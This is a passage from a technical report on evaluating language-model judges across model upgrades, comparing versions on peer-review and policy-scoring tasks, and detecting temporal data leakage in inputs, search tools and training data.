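Zhang and Yang propose that a team run a test of about 200 calls before the new judge scores anything important. The old and new versions both score the same reference cases several times, and the team asks three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the scale collapsed? | more than half the cases get the same score, or separation is below 0.30 | do not use the new judge |
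| Has the order changed? | rank agreement between versions is below that of either version with itself | rescore all cases, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | the versions fall on opposite sides of the pass mark in more than 10 percent of cases | calibrate on the reference cases |

The set must include both cases that people have identified as sound and cases they have identified as flawed, or the team can't calculate the separation between them. About 24 well-chosen cases were enough for judges that worked properly. If a result is close to a threshold, the team needs a larger sample.

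Zhang and Yang tried the test on two pairs of models served through an API. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the 48 reference cases, and separated sound from flawed proposals about as well. Their scores fell on opposite sides of the pass mark in 12.5 percent of cases, so the test recommended calibration. When both versions scored 220 other proposals, the shift was larger, at 0.73 standard deviations, and they disagreed on pass or fail for 33 percent. Calibration reduced this to 19 percent. It could not change which proposals were in the top 30 percent, because converting scores along a rising curve preserves their ranking. DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its "flash" model, and the test again recommended calibration. Zhang and Yang did not check that recommendation on a larger set.

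These trials are less conclusive than they appear, because the thresholds fixed in advance covered only the first and third questions. On the reference cases, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had a rank agreement of 0.85 with each other, and of 0.89 and 0.92 with themselves. Applying the second question literally would have meant rescoring everything. It would also have meant classing the Qwen upgrade as a change of order. Real upgrades can evidently combine several kinds of change, and small differences will trigger a rule that has no margin for sampling error. Zhang and Yang also chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, and present them as a proposal.

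The group would have to adapt the test for the 400 policies because there are only two possible verdicts. One of them always accounts for at least half the cases, so the first warning sign is uninformative. The group can ask for a score from 0 to 10 during the test, or check that model B still passes the policies that clearly should pass and fails those that clearly should not. After the switch, the group can use Li's method with the same reference cases to watch for later changes.

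### Peer reviews of the same papers by different versions

The largest recent comparison of commercial model versions is Guo (2026), *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, in which twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027. The models used the official review form, with ratings from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept.

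Claude Opus 4.6 voted to accept 62 percent of 183 randomly chosen papers, and Opus 5.5 accepted 10 percent, a fall of 52 points. On 60 papers, the acceptance rate fell by 53 points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In both comparisons, every paper whose verdict changed went from acceptance to rejection. Re-running each of the four models on up to 24 papers changed between one and five verdicts, too few for noise to explain the falls.

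The instructions don't explain the gap between the two Opus versions either. When Guo told the models that ICLR accepts about 30 percent of submissions and asked them to rate accordingly, Opus 4.6 accepted 92 percent of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 percent. But the models ran inside their providers' command-line programs, which add their own system prompts, and replacing Anthropic's prompt with a single line cut the gap from 68 to 43 points.

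The accept share fell unevenly. Across Guo's eleven comparisons of consecutive generations, it fell by 25 to 71 points in six and changed by no more than 12 points in the other five. Two of those five were rises, of 8 points from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 and 12 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol.

Guo also asked each model to rank the paper as a percentile of all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, although their accept shares differed by 44 points. The two versions agreed far more on which papers were stronger than on which deserved acceptance. But the order also changed more than it did between two runs of the same version, which correlated at 0.87 or 0.94 on another sample. Papers can therefore change order even when the verdicts all move in one direction, as they did here.

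### Swapping the critiques between versions

A review has two parts, a written critique and a rating. To find out which part had changed, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from the critiques and had each version rate both its own critiques and the other version's, without seeing the paper. The design resembles the crossed re-run, with critiques in place of data snapshots. On the 57 papers, the share of critiques rated 3 or 4 was:

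| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique by Opus 4.6 | 25% | 44% |
| Critique by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

In their full reviews, Opus 4.6 had accepted 58 percent of these papers and Opus 5.5 had accepted 14 percent. Guo splits the gap of 44 points into three terms:

- The critique term is the effect of replacing the older critique with the newer one. The share falls by 25 points when Opus 4.6 does the rating and by 37 when Opus 5.5 does, an average of −31.
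- The scorer term is the effect of replacing the older scorer with the newer one. The share rises by 19 points on the older critiques and by 7 on the newer ones, an average of +13.
- The verdict term compares how much more generous each version was in its full review than when it rated its own critique. For Opus 4.6 the difference was 58 − 25 = 33 points, and for Opus 5.5 it was 14 − 7 = 7, so the term is 7 − 33 = −26.

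The three add up to −44. Opus 5.5 wrote more damaging critiques and was less likely to give a paper a better rating than its own critique supported. But it was more lenient than the other model when it had only a critique to go on.

The same split looks different for other pairs of models, and it changes when the scorer can read the paper as well as the critique:

| Pair and design | Total change | Critique | Scorer | Verdict |
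|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 5.5, critique only, 79 papers | −51 | −35 | +14 | −30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to 4 Hydrogen, critique only, 24 papers | −71 | −51 | +1 | −21 |
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, critique only, 24 papers | −25 | −4 | 0 | −21 |
| Opus 4.6 to 5.5, with the paper, 22 papers | −68 | −36 | −14 | −18 |
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, with the paper, 24 papers | −25 | −21 | −12 | +9 |

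With the paper in view, Opus 5.5 was the stricter scorer, so it would be wrong to call either version lenient or strict without describing the task. The critique term for Opus is more robust. It stayed at −35 when GPT-6.1 Sol rated all the critiques, so it does not depend on a version rating its own work. It was still −24 after another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language.

One reason may be that Opus 5.5 raised more objections. The rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these against the text of 30 papers and classified 83 percent of Opus 5.5's points and 87 percent of Opus 4.6's as supported. By that check, most of the extra objections were not invented, but a paper can have that many real weaknesses and still deserve acceptance.

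Zhang and Yang reached a compatible result more simply, by having a model compare the rationales from the old and new versions. Among proposals whose scores moved by at least a point, the two rationales had the same substance in 46 percent of cases for Qwen, 19 percent for Gemma and 16 percent for Mistral. In both studies, the text usually changed when the score did. The swap also measures how much the text affects a scorer's rating, but it does not show that the text records why the original model chose its rating.

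### What the models remembered

A newer version usually also has later training data, so some of its changed verdicts could come from memorized training data. Guo reduced this risk by using papers the conference had not yet decided on, and separately tested the models' recall of older papers.

One test gave the models only the titles of 60 papers from the previous year's conference. Opus 5.5 recognised 28 and named a first author for 27 of them, all correctly. It recognised none of 20 invented titles. Opus 4.6 recognised one of the 60. Any comparison of the two models on papers that have already been decided would therefore mix the effect of changing the judge with the effect of leakage.

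A model's claim to recognise a paper is poor evidence that it has seen the paper before. While reviewing papers from the new conference, Opus 4.6 claimed to recognise 19 of 284, but all 19 had first appeared online at least three months after the model's release. These false claims may matter, because the same version also claimed to recognise 11 papers from the previous year and accepted all 11. Guo would have expected about five acceptances, based on the model's verdicts on similar papers. Opus 5.5 claimed to recognise 14 papers and accepted five, the expected number.

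Memory does not appear to explain the main result. Among the new submissions, the gap between the Opus versions was 44 to 53 points whether the papers first appeared before April 2026, from April to June, or from July on. But the gap was only 14 points on 21 papers from the previous year that neither version claimed to recognise. The size of a version effect depends heavily on the cases, so the group can't take it from a study of another task.

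### Which version is right

Measuring how a new version changes judgments does not show which version to believe. On the 24 papers in Guo's main sample, Opus 4.6 accepted 82 percent of those it reviewed and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 percent, while 31 percent of the human ratings were for acceptance. But their percentiles correlated almost equally well with the average human rating, at 0.44 and 0.43.

The human ratings are a weak standard. Across more than 36,000 submissions, one reviewer's rating correlated with the average of the other two at only 0.20. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5 scored 0.44 by this measure and a single human scored 0.23, but the interval for the difference just included zero.

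Guo also tested separate cut-offs for each version. When each version accepted the top 30 percent of papers by its own percentiles, the two Opus versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when they used their ratings. Accuracy against the human ratings did not measurably improve.

ICLR is due to announce its decisions on 16 December 2026. Guo registered the analysis plans beforehand, including a test of whether Opus 4.6 and 5.5 rank the decided papers equally well and another of the separate cut-offs. Until the decisions are out, the study is evidence that the verdicts changed, but not of whether they got better or worse. It is also a single-author preprint. The critique swap covers only one pair of versions from each provider, and the sample includes only papers posted on a preprint server, which tend to have somewhat higher ratings.

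Asking a third model to break the tie is unreliable because models differ systematically in strictness, even on identical inputs. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) found this with five models that scored the same answers to business questions. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* compared five judges with human votes on nine AI systems. The judges' rank agreement with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, and two large Claude models agreed with the voters less closely than the small Claude Haiku did. Haiku's closer match to the voters' preferences does not show that its verdicts were more correct.

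Requiring two judges from different providers to agree removed some wrong conclusions in that study, but mainly by filtering out one poor judge, GPT-6 Luna. Requiring a second judge to agree with Luna left a conclusion for only 35 percent of the comparisons. Requiring two good judges to agree brought no improvement, and without human votes nobody could have known which situation applied. The 34 policies that A passed and B failed therefore remain unmeasured even if a third model agrees with B.

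## Differences caused by changed data

After the crossed re-run, 24 policies remained whose verdict changed with the text, whichever model was used. The group can label one of these divergences a timing artefact only after finding the change in the document and connecting it to the verdict.

### How one case gets different inputs

The same case can reach the judge with different inputs for several reasons:

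- a new event: a bank adopts a new policy in June
- a revised figure: a regulator corrects the average notification time it had published for the bank
- a late record: a policy took effect in February, but the bank put it online in March
- an edited or deleted page: the bank removes a sentence, or the whole document
- a changed search index: the same query now returns other pages
- a revised reference answer: the annotators change a label from "does not meet" to "meets"

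Deleted pages are a common source of error. The software may send the judge an error page, and the judge may return "does not meet" for a policy it never received. This is a defect in the pipeline, which can be confirmed by finding the error page in the saved input.

Revising a reference label changes a model's score even if its verdicts stay the same. If model A matched the labels on 36 of 40 cases and the annotators then reverse two of those 36 labels, its accuracy falls from 90 to 85 percent. The group should therefore keep every version of the labels and score both runs against the same version.

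### The two times of a record

A database that has to reconstruct the past must store two time periods for each fact. Valid time is the period in which the fact was true in the world. Transaction time is the period in which the database listed it as true.

Suppose a bank's policy promises to inform customers "promptly". On 10 March 2026 the bank puts a new policy online, which promises notice within 72 hours and states that it has applied since 20 February. The group's database now has three rows:

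| Text | Applied from | Applied until | In database from | In database until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "promptly" | 1 Jan 2025 | open | 5 Jan 2025 | 10 Mar 2026 |
| "promptly" | 1 Jan 2025 | 20 Feb 2026 | 10 Mar 2026 | open |
| "within 72 hours" | 20 Feb 2026 | open | 10 Mar 2026 | open |

In September, someone queries the database for the text that applied on 1 March. A query by valid time alone searches the current rows and returns "within 72 hours", which nobody outside the bank could have read on 1 March. A query by both times looks for a row that covered 1 March and was in the database on that day. It returns "promptly", which is the right input for a judgment as of 1 March.

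The first answer is correct only if the question is what the bank now lists as having applied on 1 March. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a document-retrieval system that stores both times, contrasts what was true in a given year with the answer the system would have given a user at the time. Even the right row can leak later information, because its last column shows that the group dropped this text on 10 March. A judge that receives this date can infer that a new policy was coming. To prevent this, *TGMS* (2026), a database design for AI agents, hides closing dates that fall after the requested time.

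*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) points out that when each fact has only one time attached, a change in the world looks the same as a corrected record. The difference affects how to label a divergence. If the bank dropped its promise in June, the divergence may be a timing artefact. If the group's scanner had misread "72 days" as "72 hours" and somebody fixed the file in June, the March input was wrong from the start, and the scan is proof of a defect in the pipeline.

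Transaction time shows when the group stored a text, not when the bank published it, so the group also needs the publication date. If the new policy had been online since 20 February but the group's software had missed it, the sentence would have been available on 1 March.

### Revised economic figures

Economists have dealt with this problem for decades, because statistical offices publish a first estimate of a figure such as economic growth and then revise it. In *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, Croushore and Stark (2001) assembled quarterly snapshots, or "vintages", of the main US series as they stood at the time, and gave an example in which revisions affected forecasts. Their later work, which Alfalah (2026) cites in *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, found that testing a model on revised figures can make its forecast errors look deceptively low.

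The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED service gives the most accurate information available today, and its ALFRED service gives what people knew on a chosen date, according to the bank's *FRED® versus ALFRED®*. Both use the same web addresses, and the chosen date defaults to today. A program that requests growth for 2025 without setting that date therefore gets the latest revision, even if every observation it receives falls before the as-of date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes a forecasting system with date-limited data tools, warns that the system's limit on observation dates doesn't guarantee the historical version of a revised figure.

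The original values can be hard to find after a revision. Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many data collections no longer give the original numbers, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A judge asked to rate Enron as of early 2001 from such a collection would use figures that no investor had seen at the time.

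Revisions can also change the reference answer. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) includes a question on whether the first estimate of British growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the first estimate for the first quarter, which was 0.6 percent. Because the question specifies first estimates, later revisions don't change its answer.

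### Date errors in electricity data

Electricity traders in Great Britain submit orders for the next day before an auction closes at 09:50 UK time. Many rely on forecasts of wind power, solar power and demand. Alfalah examined whether researchers who reconstruct these decisions from an archive use only the forecasts traders could have had. The study matched 128,656 forecast runs from ten weather-model configurations to the closing times of this auction and a second one at 17:30, from 2022 to 2026, and identified three pitfalls.

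The first mistake is to confuse a run's issue time with its publication time. The archive labels each run with the time the weather model started, but customers typically receive the run three to seven hours later. The obvious query selects the latest run issued before the auction closed. For six of the ten configurations at one of the two auctions, the selected run was still unpublished when the auction closed on more than 99 percent of days.

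The second pitfall is mixing British clock time with universal time (UTC). Auctions follow British clock time, but the archive uses UTC, which is an hour behind British clocks in summer. The 06:00 run of GFS, an American weather model, typically came out at 09:33 UTC. The morning auction closed at 09:50 UTC in winter, 17 minutes after the run came out, but at 08:50 UTC in summer, 43 minutes before it. The obvious query therefore picked an unpublished GFS run on 0.6 percent of winter days and 99.8 percent of summer days, so a check on winter days alone would have found almost no errors. Even a query that used publication times picked an unpublished run on 98.9 percent of summer days if the software kept the closing time at 09:50 UTC all year.

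Publication delays also change over time. The 06:00 run of the German ICON model took 2.68 hours to appear in late 2021 and 3.20 hours in the second half of 2026, by which time it missed the summer auction almost every day. A rule that correctly excluded unpublished data for years can therefore start to include it without any change to the code.

The third pitfall is that measured values may be revised later. Alfalah compared a June 2026 copy of measured wind generation, solar generation and demand with an October copy. Values up to 32 days old at the time of the first copy had changed, typically by 0.9 percent for wind. The archive keeps only the latest values, so earlier revisions can't be seen and 32 days is a lower bound on how old a value can be and still change.

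Leaked forecasts sometimes looked more accurate and sometimes less. For summer demand, they seemed up to 24 percent more accurate than the latest forecast whose values were final before the auction. In another comparison they were 9 percent less accurate. For ICON's wind forecasts at the morning auction, the average effect was zero, although the two selection rules picked different runs on nearly every summer day. A result can therefore rest on later data without looking suspiciously good. These percentages come from one vendor's archive in one market, and Alfalah recommends auditing each dataset instead of reusing them.

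All three pitfalls have counterparts in the 400 policies. A policy may appear online after the date printed on it, "1 March" starts at different times in different time zones, and organisations correct pages without changing the date.

### Rewriting the future to find errors

Reading code is a poor way to find such errors. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a system that screens instant payments for money laundering. For each payment, the system calculates 29 features, which must depend only on the accounts' activity strictly before that payment.

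Abolfadl tested the feature calculations with property-based testing, in which software generates many random inputs and checks that a stated rule holds for all of them. One group of tests calculated each feature with two separate implementations and checked that the results were identical. Another group replaced every event from a given moment onward and checked that all values calculated for earlier times stayed the same. The second group can catch later data leaking into earlier values even if nobody has guessed how the leak occurs.

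The tests found three defects that had passed code review:

- An account making its first payment had a recorded history of one earlier payment instead of none, because the database query counted an empty row.
- The software mixed up an account's roles as sender and recipient, so a request for its outgoing payments returned its incoming ones.
- A feature that should have used only earlier payments included others from the same millisecond.

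Abolfadl calls all three errors violations of the date rule and expects that each would have inflated the system's measured performance, but strictly only the third let in data from the wrong time. The first two gave accounts an incorrect history, which comparing the two implementations is more likely to catch than changing the future data. The payments were simulated, so the study is evidence that such tests find errors, but not of how common the errors are in banks.

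The group can use the same method with little effort. It replaces every document it saved after 1 March with nonsense, has the software prepare the March inputs again, and compares the new inputs with the originals. Any changed character points to a leak in the software. The test doesn't involve the judge, so the noise floor is irrelevant.

### Search tools that return later pages

If the judge can search the web, the group might tell the search engine to return only pages from before 1 March. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters on about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes. A language model scored each page for information from after the cutoff.

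| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Google's pages contained information from after the cutoff more often when the cutoff was older. About 46 percent did for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, compared with 27 percent for 2025. These percentages are approximate because the scoring model agreed exactly with human annotators on 76 percent of 134 documents, though most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

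El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets past the date filter. Sites update old pages, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Sidebars put new headlines beside old articles. Some pages give a wrong date, like one marked "last updated" in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Pages can also reveal later information by what they omit. For example, a timeline of conflict up to 2025 that lists no war between the United States and Iran implies that there was none.

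A model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.24 with pages free of later information and 0.11 with pages that contained major leaks. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. This comparison covers only 93 questions, all chosen because at least one page revealed the answer, so the average benefit over all questions would be smaller.

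A single date cannot describe a page whose content keeps changing. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Yahoo Finance page with an old address and an old indexed date, whose price table extends to the present. Date filters can also fail in literature databases. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical studies, reports that records with an incomplete date came back dated 1 January, so a study from October could pass a filter with a 1 March cutoff.

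Even with a perfect date filter, today's search engine would still select and rank the results in a way that can reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018. The pages returned may all have been old, but they prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

Researchers have tried adding a second model that checks each page. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, an auditing model flagged 341 of 2,272 results that had passed the search engine's date filter. The system's own checking model had removed 320 of these, along with 577 that the auditor considered clean. Such a check also removes pages that a forecaster could properly have used. Wang and colleagues hide the question and answer from their checking model so that its decisions can't favour one outcome.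 It withheld 16 percent of 302,561 pages. Their offline archive ranks pages using only data from before the cutoff and returns the same results on every run.

A search made in September with a March date limit can return different results from a search made in March. If the judge searched the web in March, the group should give it the saved results from that search.

### Putting the old passage back

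The put-back test checks whether a particular change in the data caused a divergence. It has four steps:

1. Compare the complete inputs from the two snapshots and list every difference.
2. Write down which changed passage should affect the verdict, and why, before running anything.
3. Make a copy of the September text in which the old passage replaces the new one and everything else stays the same.
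4. Run the March text, the September text and the edited copy at least ten times each, in mixed order, with the same model, prompt and settings.

It is worth adding the reverse edit, the March text with the new wording. Suppose an insurer deleted its 72-hour sentence in June, and model B gives these results:

| Text | "Meets" in ten runs |
|---|---|
| March | 10 |
| September | 0 |
| September, with the old sentence put back | 9 |
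| March, with the sentence removed | 1 |

If model B were equally likely to pass the September text with and without the sentence, a split as uneven as nine to zero would occur about once in 8,000 tries. The group can therefore label the divergence a timing artefact and name the sentence responsible. Testing all 24 policies on four texts, with ten runs per text, takes 960 calls per model.

The result explains why the verdict changed but doesn't show whether either verdict was correct. For example, if the deleted sentence promised to inform the regulator rather than the customers, the March verdict was already wrong when it was made.

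Eight policies passed only with the combination of model B and the September text. Restoring the old passage may well bring back "does not meet", but the new wording was only part of the cause, because the policies also needed model B to pass.

If the old verdict doesn't return, the case stays unmeasured. The group may have picked the wrong passage, or the judge may be using information that isn't in the text. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that models can recall later events from their training data.

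### Changes that only appear to be the cause

Organisations often make many edits to a policy at once. If there are 30, the group can first undo all those that affect notification, then half of those, and so on until it finds the smallest set that brings the old verdict back. Some edits change the verdict only in combination. For example, the September text might drop the 72-hour deadline and also narrow the definition of "customer" to exclude private individuals, so that restoring either passage alone does not bring the old verdict back. If the March text made the promise in both the main text and an annex, restoring either may be enough. The group must also check that the edited copy is consistent, because a text that promises notice within 72 hours in one paragraph and within 30 days in the next is a new, contradictory policy.

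A change of format can look like a change of content. An organisation may move its policy from a web page to a PDF without altering a word. To test this, the group puts the March wording into the September format. If the saved input is missing the annex, the conversion lost it, which is a defect in the pipeline. If every word arrived and the verdict still changed reliably, the layout is affecting the judge's verdict. This is not a timing artefact, because the organisation's commitment is the same. If the criterion has a definite answer, at least one of the verdicts must be wrong, and somebody has to read the policy to find out which.

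Technically trivial conversions can change decisions near a threshold. When Abolfadl converted the money-laundering model to another file format, the average score changed by less than one ten-millionth, but 774 of 303,129 decisions changed and the number of alerts rose by 12 percent. Abolfadl converted the model, not its data, but a policy close to the threshold may be just as sensitive to a data conversion.

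Any edit might also affect the verdict just because it changes the text, as the placebo packets did in Zhang and Yang's experiment. As a control, the group can put back an irrelevant old passage of similar length. If this restores the old verdict as often as putting back the 72-hour sentence does, that sentence's content was not the cause.

Unstable verdicts are the easiest to misread. Many divergences on borderline policies would disappear on a second run whatever the group changed, so restoring an old postal address can seem to bring back the old verdicts even when the address made no difference. The same is true of rewording a prompt.

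Repeated runs prevent this mistake if the group compares all the verdicts and not just the majorities. If a policy gets "meets" in seven of ten runs with the old passage and three of ten without it, the majorities differ, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time. The group should run such a policy more times, with the number of runs fixed in advance, and correct for the number of policies it tests.

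A different date or a changed file is not enough to show that changed data caused the verdicts to diverge. If the group replicating the judgment can't connect a changed passage to the verdict, the divergence stays unmeasured.

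## Differences caused by knowledge from after the as-of date

The put-back test checks whether the documents caused a divergence. But model B can also judge an unchanged March document differently because its training data include events from after 1 March.

The risk depends on how much of the answer is in the supplied text. If a policy says "we will inform affected customers within 72 hours", knowledge of later events makes little difference. If it says "promptly", model B may take the missing deadline from an April announcement in its training data.

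Forecasts are most at risk because later knowledge can include the outcome being forecast. Suppose the group also asks how likely it was, as of 1 March, that each organisation would report a data breach by 31 May. If model B's training data run to the end of June, they may show which organisations did. Retrospective assessments have a similar problem. A judge will be less likely to rate a bank's safeguards on 1 March as adequate if its training data describe a breach in April.

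### How a later event reaches the verdict

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes how knowledge from after the as-of date can enter a model's judgment. An event after that date settles the outcome, and people write about it. The developer collects this text before the training cutoff, training on it changes the model's weights, and the model draws on those weights when it later judges the old case.

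Training data can leak information about an answer without containing the question. For example, an April article about a bank hiring a crisis-management firm would raise a model's estimate of the probability of a breach, even if the article didn't mention one. Searching the training data for the question or its answer would therefore miss some leakage.

### Why scores before and after the cutoff are not enough

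Testing a forecaster on past events is called backtesting. People usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions settled before its training cutoff with its scores on questions settled afterwards. If it does much better on the earlier ones, they conclude that it remembered the answers.

Zhang and Stadie point out that a backtest score mixes three things:

- Skill is the ability to forecast from the information available at the time.
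- Recency is the legitimate advantage of knowing more about the period around the training cutoff. It fades as the model's knowledge gets older.
- Leakage is remembered information about the outcome.

Recency and leakage both depend on the training cutoff, so both can make earlier questions look easier. Zhang and Stadie showed this by testing five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. They used only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, which no model could have memorised if the documentation is right. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale relative to a human crowd's forecasts. Under the usual check, this would have counted as evidence of leakage in all four.

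Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage. The questions from before the cutoff may be harder, with leakage raising their scores to match the later ones.

More questions would not help. On questions settled before the cutoff,

observed error = honest error − leakage

where the honest error is what the model would have scored using legitimate information only. The backtest measures only the left-hand side. If the average Brier score is 0.15, the honest error could be 0.15 with no leakage, or 0.25 with leakage of 0.10. Since a Brier score can't exceed 1, leakage could in principle be anything from 0 to 0.85. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot narrow this range.

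### How much a partial memory is worth

A model can benefit from leakage without remembering the outcome outright. Zhang and Stadie model this as a pull on the forecast. Let *h* be the honest forecast, *y* the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and *w* the share of the distance from h to y that the leaked information closes:

forecast = (1 − w) × h + w × y

The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error. The Brier score squares it, so if *b* is the honest squared error, the leaked forecast scores (1 − w)² × b. The improvement is

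leakage = b × w × (2 − w)

Suppose a model without later knowledge would give a breach a probability of 0.4, and the breach happened. The squared error would be 0.6², or 0.36. If the model instead gives the known outcome a weight of w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 0.7 and the squared error falls to 0.3², or 0.09. That reduction of 0.27 is 75 percent of the 0.36 reduction that full knowledge of the outcome would produce. Even w = 0.3 gives 51 percent.

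The formula also implies that leakage is concentrated in questions where the outcome was surprising (high b) and the training data covered the event well (high w). It is almost zero for a question about a small company's uneventful spring, but large for one about a widely reported breach at a bank with a good reputation. An average leakage rate for the whole batch can't show this difference.

The formula assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast towards the truth, but a false rumour in the training data could move it away from it.

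### Two ways to measure leakage

Measuring leakage requires something from outside the backtest that shows how the model would have done honestly. Zhang and Stadie describe two such references.

The first is a known training cutoff. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, but its memory of outcomes has to stop at the cutoff. If the error jumps upwards there, the size of the jump estimates the leakage. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity. It assumes that performance without leakage would not jump at that date and that the documented cutoff is about right. It measures leakage only near the cutoff, and extending the result to older questions requires assuming how performance without leakage changes over time. The jump can also understate the leakage, because the training data may lack reports from the last few weeks before the cutoff, and because some outcomes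 are practically certain before they become official.

The second reference is a clean control, a model whose training data ends before any of the outcomes were known. Suppose model B's average error rises by 0.07 from the earlier questions to the later ones, and the control's rises by 0.05. Leakage can't affect the control, so its 0.05 rise reflects recency and any difference in difficulty. The remaining 0.02 is the estimate of leakage in model B. This difference-in-differences design can estimate leakage over the whole period before the cutoff.

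In the absence of leakage, the timing of the questions has to affect the control's performance in the same way as model B's, though the control doesn't have to be as good. A weak model may gain little from recent knowledge, which makes model B's ordinary gain look like leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used the old GPT-3.5 Turbo as a control for Qwen3.5, they estimated leakage at 0.055. With GPT-5, which they had chosen in advance because its profile was closer to Qwen3.5's, they found no significant leakage.

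### Testing the methods on planted leakage

To check the estimators against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions. Both copies therefore gained the same recent background knowledge.

The copy with the answers scored better the more often it had read them. Its advantage on the Brier scale was about 0.01 with one document per question, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. The copies scored about the same on questions with no documents. With 64 documents, the advantage ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicts this pattern, although it overestimated the advantage on the hardest questions.

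The method based on the cutoff also worked, but it overstated the gain. It found a jump of 0.052 in the copy with the answers and 0.012 in the other, while the true average gain per question was 0.024. Part of the excess arose because 83 percent of the planted outcomes were "no". The copy with the answers had learned to lean towards "no", which hurt its forecasts on later questions and made the jump larger. A jump therefore measures the total effect of leakage around the cutoff, and the group shouldn't subtract it from the score of each question.

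### What the methods found in commercial models

Tests of recent models have mostly found no significant leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with two models whose training ended in January 2026, and found no significant jump at the four models' own cutoffs. In a separate analysis, five models looked contaminated in the simple before-and-after comparison, but none showed significant leakage with GPT-5 as the control.

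The models may still contain knowledge from after the as-of date, because the tests could reliably detect only effects of at least roughly 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. Only the most precise of them would have been likely to detect the 0.052 jump caused by the planted documents.

GPT-5.5 was the exception, with a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95 percent interval 0.057 to 0.124) compared with earlier GPT-5 models. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts those models made before the outcomes were known, so they can't contain leakage. This is fairly strong evidence of leakage near GPT-5.5's cutoff, but it rests on only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff and 339 on the other. Compared with the two newer models, the jump at the same cutoff was 0.034, which was not significant.

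The same test also worked on a programming benchmark with documented contamination. GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9 percentage points at its cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 at its own, with no significant drop at any other date tested.

### Telling the model to ignore later events

The easiest precaution is to add a line to the prompt such as "use only information from before 1 March 2026". This works fairly well when the question is directly about something the model should ignore, but much less well when the later knowledge is only indirectly relevant.

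Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested instructions to answer as of an earlier date. The instruction changed the answer as intended about 82.5 percent of the time on direct questions, such as who was president in a given year, but only about 19.2 percent of the time on questions where a later event had affected the answer. For example, a model told to answer as of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because nobody then knew about the pandemic. Models often gave the actual year, 2021. Most forecasts involve questions of this second kind.

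Better prompt wording helps somewhat. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had models first restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. On a stricter version of the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5 to 66.4 percent. Asking GPT-4o instead to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1 percent, possibly because the reasoning brought up the later facts.

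Reasoning models may behave differently. On the indirect questions, Gao and colleagues measured success rates of 48 to 72 percent for OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 13 to 20 percent for two ordinary models. Reasoning models are also better at putting events in chronological order. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, found that GPT-4.1 ordered five historical events correctly in only 45 percent of trials and never ordered 20 correctly. GPT-5 made no ordering errors in their tests at medium or high reasoning effort.

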